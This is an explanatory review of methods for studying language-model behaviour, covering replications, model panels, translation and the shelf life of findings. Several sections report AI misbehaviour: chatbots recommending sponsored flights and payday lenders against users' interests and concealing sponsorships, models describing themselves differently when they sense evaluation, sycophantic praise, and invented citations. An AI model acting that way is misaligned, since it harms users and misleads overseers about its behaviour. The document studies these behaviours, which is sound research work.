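The example about dividing money comes from *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), in which economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford studied models with a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. A keeps the rest if B accepts and everything if B refuses, so A should offer nothing if A cares only about money.

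Most of the models offered close to half, regardless of the size of the pot. To measure this apparent fairness, Cook and colleagues fitted a standard formula for the value that A places on an offer:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money A keeps. α measures A's dislike of keeping more than half, and β measures A's dislike of giving more than half. If α is above 0.5, A does better by offering half than by offering nothing. The researchers cite an estimate for people that corresponds to an α of about 0.42. For eight of the nine models with estimates, α was between 1.5 and 3.7, so these models seemed much more averse to inequality than people.

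The offers depended on the model's role, however. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot when asked to advise Player A, but offered about 45% when playing as Player A. The researchers then presented the game as a trade in which a currency dealer may offer a buyer a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the dealer sells at full price, so the payoffs are the same as before. Offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

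The formula contains only payoffs, so a model that followed it would offer the same share in both versions. The currency result therefore counts against α as a fixed property of the model. It is weaker evidence against fairness in the ordinary sense, because a fair-minded person might share a windfall with a stranger and see no reason to give a financial institution a discount. The researchers note that people also share less when the other party is more distant.

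The equal offers may also come from models recalling published research, since some recognised the game and referred to studies of it. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if B refuses, but in this game A loses nothing if B refuses. Phi 4 may have been recalling an answer to the ultimatum game, in which case its offer shows neither generosity nor selfishness.

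A model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached an answer, but it can suggest a rival hypothesis to test. Here, a researcher could state clearly that A loses nothing if B refuses, ask the model to calculate both players' payoffs, and only then ask for an offer. If the offer stays near half, it is less likely that the model confused the two games. The currency version tests several things at once because it hides the famous game, removes the personal relationship and changes the subject to finance. The researchers found their alternative versions through considerable trial and error, so the size of the effect may not be typical of other rewordings.

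### Theory of mind in 2023

Familiar tests caused a similar dispute over theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs says Sally will look in the basket. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such stories. GPT-3.5 predicted the false beliefs correctly 90% of the time, about as well as a seven-year-old, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*. *Have AI Chatbots Developed Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that GPT-4 reached 95%.

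Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to theory-of-mind stories without changing the principle, and the results reversed. One change made a container transparent. Suppose a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn. Someone who sees only the label will expect chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn. A model that has learned the usual pattern of these stories will still answer "chocolate".

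The alterations showed that a high score on the standard stories does not establish a general ability to reason about beliefs, but they could not show what the models lacked. To solve the transparent version, a model has to infer that the person can see through the bag, that she therefore knows what is inside, and that she will trust what she sees over the label. A mistake at any step gives the wrong answer. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues) examines why models fail such alterations.

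A simple follow-up is to add the sentence "She looks through the bag and sees the popcorn." If the model then answers correctly, it probably failed earlier because it missed that she could see through the bag, not because it couldn't reason about her beliefs. People should answer the altered stories too. If many of them also make mistakes, the alteration is less trivial than it looks.

FORRT's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists Ullman's work as a failed replication of Kosinski's. That label is misleading because Ullman changed the stories. The results count against the broader conclusion Kosinski drew, but they do not contradict the scores Kosinski reported on the original stories. Ullman's paper also appeared in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 was released, so it did not test Kosinski's strongest case.

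Neither set of results can be carried over to current models. Giving them Ullman's stories would be a poor test, because the stories have been online since 2023 and may be in the training data. A model that solves them might reason well about beliefs or might have learned about transparent bags. A researcher would have to write new alterations and keep them offline until the test. The test would also have to include some stories in which the usual answer is still right, because otherwise a model could score well just by reversing it.

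### Copied choices and signs of a test

A model can also take an apparent preference from the prompt itself. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models saw people's choices between amounts of two invented currencies, such as 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. That choice shows only that people prefer larger amounts. When the models then chose for themselves, they strongly favoured whichever currency the people had picked, though the effect weakened as following the people's choice became more costly. In its explanations, GPT-4o always treated the people's choice as a preference for the currency. A researcher who included this example in every prompt would find a stable preference for Tenits, but swapping the currencies in the example would reverse it.

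A model may also answer differently when the context suggests that someone might judge its responses. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable in such contexts. Personality questionnaires are especially prone to this problem because a long list of statements about oneself is easy to recognise as a test. Asking one item per conversation makes the test harder to recognise. If the model describes itself more favourably in the full questionnaire than in the single-item conversations, it may be reacting to the test, although its own earlier answers could also have influenced it.

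Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have recognised the prompts as research, and that it is unclear how this would have affected the results. The problem is difficult to remove because a realistic request contains more detail than a survey question, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from the detail instead of the missing signs of a test. Researchers can keep the detail the same in both versions and add a sentence to one of them saying that the conversation is part of an evaluation. This measures the effect of telling the model about the evaluation, but the model may still have recognised the other version as a test.

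Researchers disagree about whether to hide the experiment from the model. Cook and colleagues disguised their games to discourage memorised answers. They also describe Gui and Toubia's opposite proposal, to tell the model exactly what varies between conditions. A model shown only one condition may infer differences the researcher did not intend, as in the malaria example, where a change of country also changes what the news implies. Telling the model that only the country differs would prevent this, but it would also reveal that the study is about nationality. A model trained to avoid discrimination might then give equal answers when it otherwise would not. Running both versions shows how much the answers depend on what the model is told about the experiment.

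## Repeating a study on other models and in other languages

A survey study of GPT-4o in English supports a claim only about GPT-4o in English. To show that the result holds for language models in general and doesn't depend on English, a researcher has to ask other models the same questions and repeat the survey in other languages. These tests extend the original study, so a different answer from Claude, or in Lithuanian, limits the claim without refuting the result.

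### Choosing the models

Comparing models that differ in only one respect is the best way to find the cause of a result, but a test of how widely the result holds should use models that differ as much as possible. A small study can include some comparisons of each kind.

| Comparison | Likely cause if the answers differ |
|---|---|
| One model with reasoning on and off | The reasoning |
| A large and a small model from the same family | Size, or training that differs with size |
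| Models of similar ability from different developers | The developers' data and training methods |

Reasoning affects some models' answers much more than others'. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had each model fill in workplace questionnaires as those employees. They ran six of the models with both minimal and high reasoning. Only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did answers differ clearly more between the two settings than between repeat runs. A study that tests reasoning on only one model could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion about others.

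A reasonable minimum for a claim about language models in general is to test one large and one small model from each of three or four developers, including at least one downloadable model.

### Why ten models are not ten independent cases

Developers train models on overlapping text, and some also train a model on another model's answers. A small model trained on GPT-4o's outputs may repeat GPT-4o's opinions, so its agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence.

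Suppose a study tests four GPT models, three Claude models, two Llama models and a small model trained on GPT outputs. The GPT models and the small model answer Yes, and the rest answer No. Half the models answer Yes, but they represent only one of three lines of descent. The researcher should report each model's result, then group the models by developer and known training history. The grouping will be imperfect because developers often do not disclose what they trained their models on.

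Tests with right answers give some idea of how much models have in common, because researchers can check whether two models make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of k models into an equivalent number of independent models:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 2.8, or about 3.6, independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that graded the same items had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

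Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only modestly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Having the same developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points in a set of 349 models and by 2.2 points in a set of 71. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a study that tests only the leading models may find more agreement than there is among models in general.

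In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, the errors correlated at 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. By the formula, ten models from the same family would be worth 2.4 independent ones, and ten from different families would be worth 3.0. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors were not distinguishably more correlated in pairs from the same family than in other pairs.

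Models from different leading developers can also make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, three models give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

These figures can't be applied directly to opinion questions, which have no errors to correlate. The closest evidence comes from the simulated employees, where Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found an average similarity of 0.77 between models from the same company and 0.73 between models from different companies, with 1 meaning identical patterns of answers. Counting developers instead of models is therefore an improvement, but it probably still overstates the evidence.

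The correction matters only for claims about models in general. If the claim is that these ten models answered Yes, then all ten count.

### Five prompting techniques on six models

Vaugrante and colleagues tested on new models five published claims about how changing the prompt affects a model's reasoning. Many published test questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, so they picked 150 tasks by hand from each of five collections, 750 in all. The collections covered common sense, arithmetic, science, questions that need several steps, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

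In June 2024 they gave the tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, at temperature 0. Each model answered every task with the plain prompt and with each technique. They asked each model to put its final answer after a marker, so it could reason first. The table compares the original results with the new ones.

| Technique | Added to the prompt | Original result | New result |
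|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up by about 36% on average | No average change |
| ExpertPrompting | A description of the model as an expert | GPT-4's answers rated better 48.5% of the time | Up 1%, not significant |
| EmotionPrompting | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | A claimed gain of 115% | Up 1%, not significant |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a well-educated or poorly educated user | Worse answers for the poorly educated user | Down 1% with either biography, not significant |
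| Re-Reading | The task a second time | Accuracy up by 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant gains for both Llama 3 models only |

The evidence is strongest against the emotional phrases. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the claimed 115% gain as an average of 2.58% over all 11 phrases (4.42% on one collection of tests). Their own experiment found no significant gain for any model on any collection. *Sticks and Stones* describes a separate retest with 200 to 1,319 items per condition, compared with 13 to 20 in the original. Emotional prompts scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral ones, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

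Two of the other failed replications are weaker evidence because they measured a different outcome from the original studies. The expert-role study compared the overall quality of answers, as rated by a language model, and the sandbagging study measured truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions. Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy on reasoning tasks in both cases. A model might repeat more misconceptions to a poorly educated user and still solve arithmetic problems equally well for everyone.

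Chance is a very unlikely explanation for Re-Reading's gains on Llama 3, with p-values below 0.001 for both model sizes. The lack of a significant gain on GPT-3.5 doesn't contradict the original study, which reported an average gain of only 2.7% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If a model gets about 80% of tasks right, comparing two independent sets of 750 answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points, so it would usually miss a true gain of 3 points. Both prompts used the same tasks, so a paired analysis would have been more sensitive.

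### Whether newer models explain the missing gain

The main objection to treating the chain-of-thought result as a refutation is that newer models often reason without being told to, whereas the original study used models from 2022 or earlier.

The length of the answers supports this objection. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters with the plain prompt and 931 with the added instruction, so it was often explaining its answer in both conditions. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared eight prompting techniques with everything else fixed. Only the techniques that involved asking the model to reason improved accuracy, and a more elaborate request made little difference. Repeating the prompt did not improve accuracy.

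The objection is weaker for GPT-3.5, which often didn't reason by default. The experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues was large enough to detect a gain close to the original 36%, so it is evidence against a gain of that size for GPT-3.5 on these tasks. It doesn't rule out a smaller gain, or a large one on other kinds of task. GPT-3.5 benefited more than GPT-4o, though neither change was significant.

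Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) partly address the objection in the final version of their work, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*. They added two older open models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a sixth technique, Rephrase-and-Respond, in which the model restates the question before answering. They again found almost no significant differences for nearly all the techniques. Older models are less likely to reason by default, so they make a fairer test. However, a weak model may not benefit from writing out its reasoning because that reasoning is poor.

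The replications therefore undermine the advice that adding one of these phrases will generally improve a model's answers. They do not show that the step-by-step instruction had no effect on 2022 models. A better test would give each model three prompts: one that asks for only the answer, one that leaves the format open, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. If the step-by-step prompt beats the answer-only prompt but not the open one, reasoning helps and the model already does it unprompted.

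The same explanation may apply to Re-Reading. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the prompt made little difference when models reasoned step by step, with five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. Models that reason step by step often start by restating the question, so they have in effect already read it twice. This doesn't fully explain why Llama 3 benefited, because the larger Llama 3 model also worked through the options in an example that Vaugrante and colleagues print.

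### Sponsored recommendations on twelve models

A 2026 study by Wu and colleagues tested whether chatbots put a company's interests before the user's. In one experiment, the system prompt made the model a travel assistant for a website that some airlines sponsored. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost about half as much. Most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight.

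*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in May 2026 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models not in the original. It ran each experiment 100 times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the models favoured the sponsor.

| Behaviour | Lowest and highest of the twelve models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the sponsored flight | 17 to 81 | 61 | 45 |
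| Brings up a sponsored airline when the user has asked to book another | 8 to 95 | 11 | 79 |
| Promotes a study tool to a user with a maths problem the model could solve | 1 to 100 | 58 | 4 |
| Promotes a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 79 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every model sometimes recommended the sponsored flight, but only three did so in more than half their runs. The general finding that sponsorship can influence a chatbot replicated well. The claim that most models recommend the sponsored flight holds here only if an occasional recommendation counts. An average would be almost meaningless for the study tools, since one model promoted them in 1% of runs and two promoted them in every run.

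The payday-lender result was the most consistent across models. It came from a search for words such as "payday loan", which also counts answers that warn against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 random replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that estimate, because even if none of them had been miscounted, the true error rate could be about 11%. The rate of promotion would still be very high after correcting for an overcount of that size.

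The tendency to recommend the expensive flight more often to richer users also held. All ten open-weight models showed it, though the difference was significant for only three. GPT-3.5 recommended the expensive flight 10% to 15% of the time to a user with $500 and about 90% of the time to one with $200,000. The commission the website earned made almost no difference.

Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o, with a 95% interval of 36% to 55%, much lower than the rate of about 71% implied by the original study's statistical model. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. But they also used GPT-4o to classify the replies, as Wu and colleagues had, so a different version of the classifier could have changed the measured rate even if the replies were the same.

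The choice of judge had a large effect. When three models classified the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, they put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47% (GPT-4o), 65% (gpt-oss-120b) and 71% (GPT-4o-mini). They disagreed even more about how often replies concealed the sponsorship, which gpt-oss-120b put at 5% and the other two at about 33%. Someone who changed both the judge and the models being studied could have mistaken these gaps for differences between the models being studied.

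One effect was so large that the choice of judge made little difference. Maier and colleagues added a request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations from the open-weight models fell from 47% to 1% with GPT-4o as the judge, and to no more than 2% with either of the others. Despite the paper's title, the table may not account for most of the drop, because telling the model only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%.

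Their first attempt also shows how code that works for one model can fail silently on another. They had limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, and a reasoning model acting as judge used them all before giving a verdict, so the software recorded every reply as unclear and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. Some models returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning, so the software stored empty replies. In another case, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so the judge marked the user as having been told about them.

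None of these failures stopped the program or produced an obvious error. Before comparing models, a researcher should count the empty, cut-off and unclear answers for each one and read a few complete replies. A model that seems to behave very differently from the rest may just be formatting its answers differently.

### A temperature effect in GPT-4o but not in Claude

Sometimes a finding appears in one model and seems to be absent from another. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. The experiment used 100 sets of claims, each presented in three orders and at five temperatures.

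Helzner measured how closely the choices followed expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the statistical model he fitted, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × u), where u is the option's expected utility and α is the sensitivity to differences in utility. If two options have expected utilities of 0.60 and 0.55, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen when α is 20 and a 95% chance when α is 60.

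For GPT-4o, α fell by about 31 for each one-point rise in temperature (90% interval: 8 to 66), so higher temperatures seemed to make its choices less sensitive to utility. When Helzner then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same task, the estimated fall was only 3.6, with an interval from a fall of 54 to a rise of 39.

Helzner compared the two slopes directly and found a probability of 0.82 that GPT-4o's was steeper, which is modest evidence that temperature affects GPT-4o's decisions more than Claude's. The results don't show that temperature has no effect on Claude's decisions, because Claude's interval is wide enough to include the fall of 31 found for GPT-4o. The interval was wide partly because Anthropic allowed temperatures only up to 1, while the GPT-4o experiment went up to 1.5.

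The finding did not recur, but the experiment does not establish whether the models differ. Running both at the same temperatures between 0 and 1, with more sets of claims, would be a better test. Even then, the same temperature may affect two companies' models differently, so a difference in the slopes could come from the temperature setting as well as from how the models make decisions.

### Changing the language

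Translating a questionnaire can change a model's answers much more than rerunning it in the same language does. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same 30 employee profiles with the questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, on scales of five or seven points. Two runs in the same language differed by 0.05 points.

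The change was small compared with the length of the scales, and items that scored high in one language usually scored high in the other (correlation 0.89). The size of the change varied between models, from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok. The figure of 0.26 ignores the direction of each change, so increases on some items and decreases on others could partly cancel out in a total score.

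The models in this study simulated respondents by predicting how particular Lithuanian employees would answer. A change of language may affect these predictions differently from answers a model gives as itself. The comparison is most useful for showing that a language effect can be about five times as large as run-to-run noise, so a study in English alone can give very consistent results that do not hold in Lithuanian. The effect can be much larger on other questions, as it was when Mistral Large was asked to vote on Swiss referendums in German and Romansh.

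A difference between languages may come from the translation instead of the language. Even in English, a model can answer differently depending on whether a question says "satisfied" or "content", and a translator has to make many such choices. Researchers can check for this by commissioning a second, independent translation. For example, if the answers to two Lithuanian versions differ from each other as much as either set differs from the answers to the English one, the wording is enough to explain the difference between languages.

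Translation may also change a question's meaning. "Does the government spend too much on defence?" could refer to the United States in English and to Lithuania in Lithuanian, so a model could answer No to one and Yes to the other without contradicting itself. Naming the country in both versions removes this problem. Before the study, a bilingual reader should check both versions for such shifts and for differences in the strength of the answer options, since "Strongly agree" may have no exact equivalent.

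The researcher also has to decide how much of the prompt to translate. Translating everything shows what answers a Lithuanian user would get. Translating only the question, and keeping the instructions and answer options in English, helps locate the cause of any difference between the languages. In either case, the researcher should rerun the original English prompt in the same session and include Lithuanian answers in the hand-coded sample.

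## How long findings hold on newer models

A finding can hold for every leading model when a study is published and for hardly any of them two years later. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seldom invented a citation, though some other models still do. The 55% figure no longer describes leading models well, but the new result doesn't suggest that Walters and Wilder were wrong.

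### Fifty claims on twenty models

Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, re-tested 50 widely cited claims about language models. They ran each test on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. The panel included small and large models, some downloadable and some closed.

For each claim, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates, and read off its value on 30 September 2026. They then compared that value with the original paper's:

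relative effect size = effect now ÷ effect in the original study

A relative effect size of 1 means the effect has kept its original strength, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou call a claim expired if the value is 0.2 or less. If the trend line for invented citations ended at 5%, the relative effect size would be 5 ÷ 55, or 0.09, so the claim would have expired. It would count as expired at any rate up to 11%.

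| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with questions that require combining two facts, inventing names of software packages, judges' preference for longer answers, some social biases |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
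| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Queen and Zou report that most of the claims had expired or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. According to a Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), the claims date from late 2022 to late 2025, and the expired ones lasted about 16 months on average. It also reports that models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic six weeks after a paper described the behavior, while their tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

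The 16-month average understates how long findings last because it excludes the 28 claims that have not expired. Gubailovsky reports that about 60% of the effects were still visible in new models two years after publication. If "visible" means above the one-fifth threshold, the typical claim takes more than two years to expire.

### Why failures fade and preferences last

Most of the claims that no longer hold describe things models could not do, while most of those that persisted or grew stronger are about preferences and judgment. One likely reason is that tasks such as letter counting have right answers, so developers can score them automatically, train on any number of similar problems and check whether the next release does better. General improvements in reasoning also help, even if nobody works on a particular failure.

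Questions about preferences usually have no correct answer. Few customers would notice that a model picks some "random" numbers more often than others, so a developer has little reason to fix it. Training can even reward a habit. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model praised almost any idea a user had. Gubailovsky reports that the company admitted relying too much on users' immediate approval or disapproval of answers.

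Two of the claims about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fit this explanation well. The claim that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them no longer holds for newer models. Models also praise whatever the user prefers, and this effect is stronger in newer models. Developers can test whether a model abandons correct answers by using questions with known answers, but it is much harder to mark praise as wrong.

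This division has exceptions, though. Two expired findings, that models leave more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English and that they leak private details from meeting summaries, do not simply reflect a lack of ability. The pattern is even weaker by topic. Five of the nine claims about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or strengthened and seven faded to some degree. That 30% is only slightly above the 22% for all 50 claims, and its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%.

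Survey studies mostly concern opinions and preferences, and a model's particular opinions can change between versions even when its general habits persist. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion-poll questions changed between March and June 2023. A finding that models favour their own output could hold through many updates, but a finding that a certain model opposes the death penalty might be out of date after the next one.

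### What the verdicts depend on

Queen and Zou chose famous claims, which probably fade faster than most. Striking results attract more attention and are more often overestimates, so re-tests would tend to find smaller effects even if models never changed. Developers also have more reason to fix a well-known problem, and the original prompts spread across the internet, where new models can learn the answers in training. For example, a model that correctly counts three r's in "strawberry" may have memorised the answer.

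A little-known finding about GPT-4o and the footbridge dilemma is less exposed to these pressures. But small studies are more likely to report a chance result, which would also fail a re-test. The 44% is therefore a poor guide to how many small survey studies will hold up.

Whether a finding is judged to hold also depends on which original figure the new result is compared with. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) reported rates of invented references for three models. If a new model invented 10% of its references on both that paper's task and the one used by Walters and Wilder, the calculated change would depend on which study and which model supplied the original rate.

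| Original figure | Rate then | Relative effect size at 10% now | Expired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, GPT-3.5 | 39.6% | 0.25 | No |
| Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, GPT-4 | 28.6% | 0.35 | No |
| Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, Bard | 91.4% | 0.11 | Yes |

The new model behaves the same in all four rows, but a claim about the original model expires more easily the worse that model was. A report should therefore give the current rate as well as the ratio, because a student whose references are 10% fake still has a serious problem.

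An effect can also reverse. Queen and Zou's trend line for models' preference for AI-written abstracts crosses zero, so newer models tend to prefer human-written ones. Queen and Zou correctly count the original claim as expired, but a reader might wrongly infer that the bias has disappeared.

Averaging over a panel can hide models in which an effect is still strong, as Queen and Zou acknowledge. Suppose 16 models show 5% of the original effect and the other four, all from one developer, show 70%. The average is 18%, so the claim counts as expired even though it still largely holds for that developer's models. The panel's trend over time can also mislead if its newer models are mostly large and its older ones mostly small, because the trend would then mix the effects of date and size.

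A straight trend line can mislead when an effect disappears suddenly. If models were released at regular intervals over the 27 months, with the full effect in the first half and none in the second, a straight line fitted to the results would cross the one-fifth mark more than five months after the effect vanished. If only the newest fifth of the models lacked the effect, the line would end at 0.32, and the claim would not count as expired even though it was false of every recent model. A plot of the individual models would reveal both problems.

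Finally, a finding judged to have expired no longer holds for recently released models, but many people may still be using older ones. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. Those citations remain in the literature despite the release of better models in 2026.

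### How old the evidence is when it appears

Findings are often already old when readers see them. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with each other or with some standard. The median age of the newest model tested in each publication was 474 days, or almost 16 months.

| Year of publication | Median age of newest model (days) | Published after a successor's release |
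|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 | 92% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 97% |

The 2023 figure is low partly because few such models had existed for long. Between 2025 and 2026 the median age fell slightly, but the share of studies overtaken by a newer model kept rising because developers were releasing models so quickly. A successor may behave like the model it replaced, so these figures do not measure how many findings were out of date.

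Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model studied was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. In 81% of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. Some of the delay before submission may come from analysis, writing or rejection by other journals, and some from researchers choosing a model that was already old. We can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

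*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, recommends posting a preprint before peer review. Turner's example is an April 2026 journal article reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, although it had tested only GPT-4o. A preprint would have avoided the months of delay from peer review, but not the time before submission.

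Preprints test somewhat newer models than journal articles. In Gabashvili's data, the newest model tested was 218 days old when a preprint went online and 299 days old when a journal received an article. After adjustment for year and for how she had found the papers, the gap was 109 days. It was no longer significant in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model each study had tested. That adjustment may remove too much, since testing newer models is the advantage in question.

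Medical research shows a similar delay. *Publishing at the speed of a moving target* (Kim, Landman and Sundaram, 2026), which Gabashvili cites, covers 5,343 medical publications. The newest model in each was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and a newer release was available for 94% of the papers. The health-related part of Gabashvili's collection has the same median.

Researchers are moving on from each model sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and used a language model to separate papers that had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak. With each later year of release, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model's lifespan is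 less than half that of one released three years earlier.

Trišović's figures describe how long scientists use a model, not how long findings about it stay true. A finding about a model that nobody uses may still be accurate. But when a model is used for a shorter time, the same publication delay matters more, because fewer readers will still be using the model when the study appears.

### Claim currency

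Iacono (2026) argues in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that age alone is a bad reason to reject a study, though some people respond to these delays by dismissing any study of an old model. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson warns that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Iacono separates model age, the time between a model's release and a study's publication, from claim currency, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after models and products have changed.

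Iacono contrasts two ways to report the same experiment, one being that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 and the other that large language models score 68%. The first stays true however many models come out because, as Iacono puts it, "a dated result remains evidence about the system that was actually tested". The second was a generalisation from the start, and each new model could contradict it.

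He also audited 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 35 had tested at least one model family that already had a successor, but only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. He picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. Nobody has yet validated his proposed division of claims by how quickly they age.

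Without testing a newer model, researchers can only guess whether it still has a problem found in an older one. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, discusses a study in which people who used GPT-4o to look into health problems succeeded less often than people who used other sources, such as Google. He says GPT-5.4 might do better, but someone would have to show it by experiment. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) similarly write in *Frontier Lag* that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth" when discussing their own survey of outdated models in research.

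### False from the start or no longer true

If a new model does not show an effect, the original claim may have been true and gone out of date, or it may never have been true. The relative effect size is the same in both cases. Running the original model version again, if it still exists, splits the ratio into two parts:

effect now ÷ original effect = (re-run effect ÷ original effect) × (effect now ÷ re-run effect)

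The first part shows how well the original result replicates, and the second shows how much the effect has changed between models. In each of these invented examples, the original study reported an effect of 60 points and a new model shows 10, so the relative effect size is 10/60, or 0.17.

| Original version, run again | Re-run ÷ original | Now ÷ re-run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 points | 0.97 | 0.17 | The claim was true and is out of date |
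| 12 points | 0.20 | 0.83 | The original figure was too high |
| 35 points | 0.58 | 0.29 | The original figure was too high, and the effect has also faded |

The re-run needs enough answers to make these ratios meaningful, and even a dated model version can change if its developer alters the filters or software around it. Often the re-run is impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in one study were no longer available when checked. In such cases, other tests can provide weaker evidence.

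| Test | Result if the claim was false | Result if it stopped being true |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analyse the saved answers | An error or a selective analysis explains the effect | The published figure stands |
| Test downloadable models from the same period | Most show no effect | Several show the effect |
| Test successive versions from the same developer | Even the oldest available version shows no effect | Older versions show it and newer ones do not |

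The study's own figures don't support the claim that emotional phrases improve performance by 115%. They show an average gain of 2.58%, which gives a relative effect size of 0.02, so the claim was already unsupported before anyone tested it on newer models.

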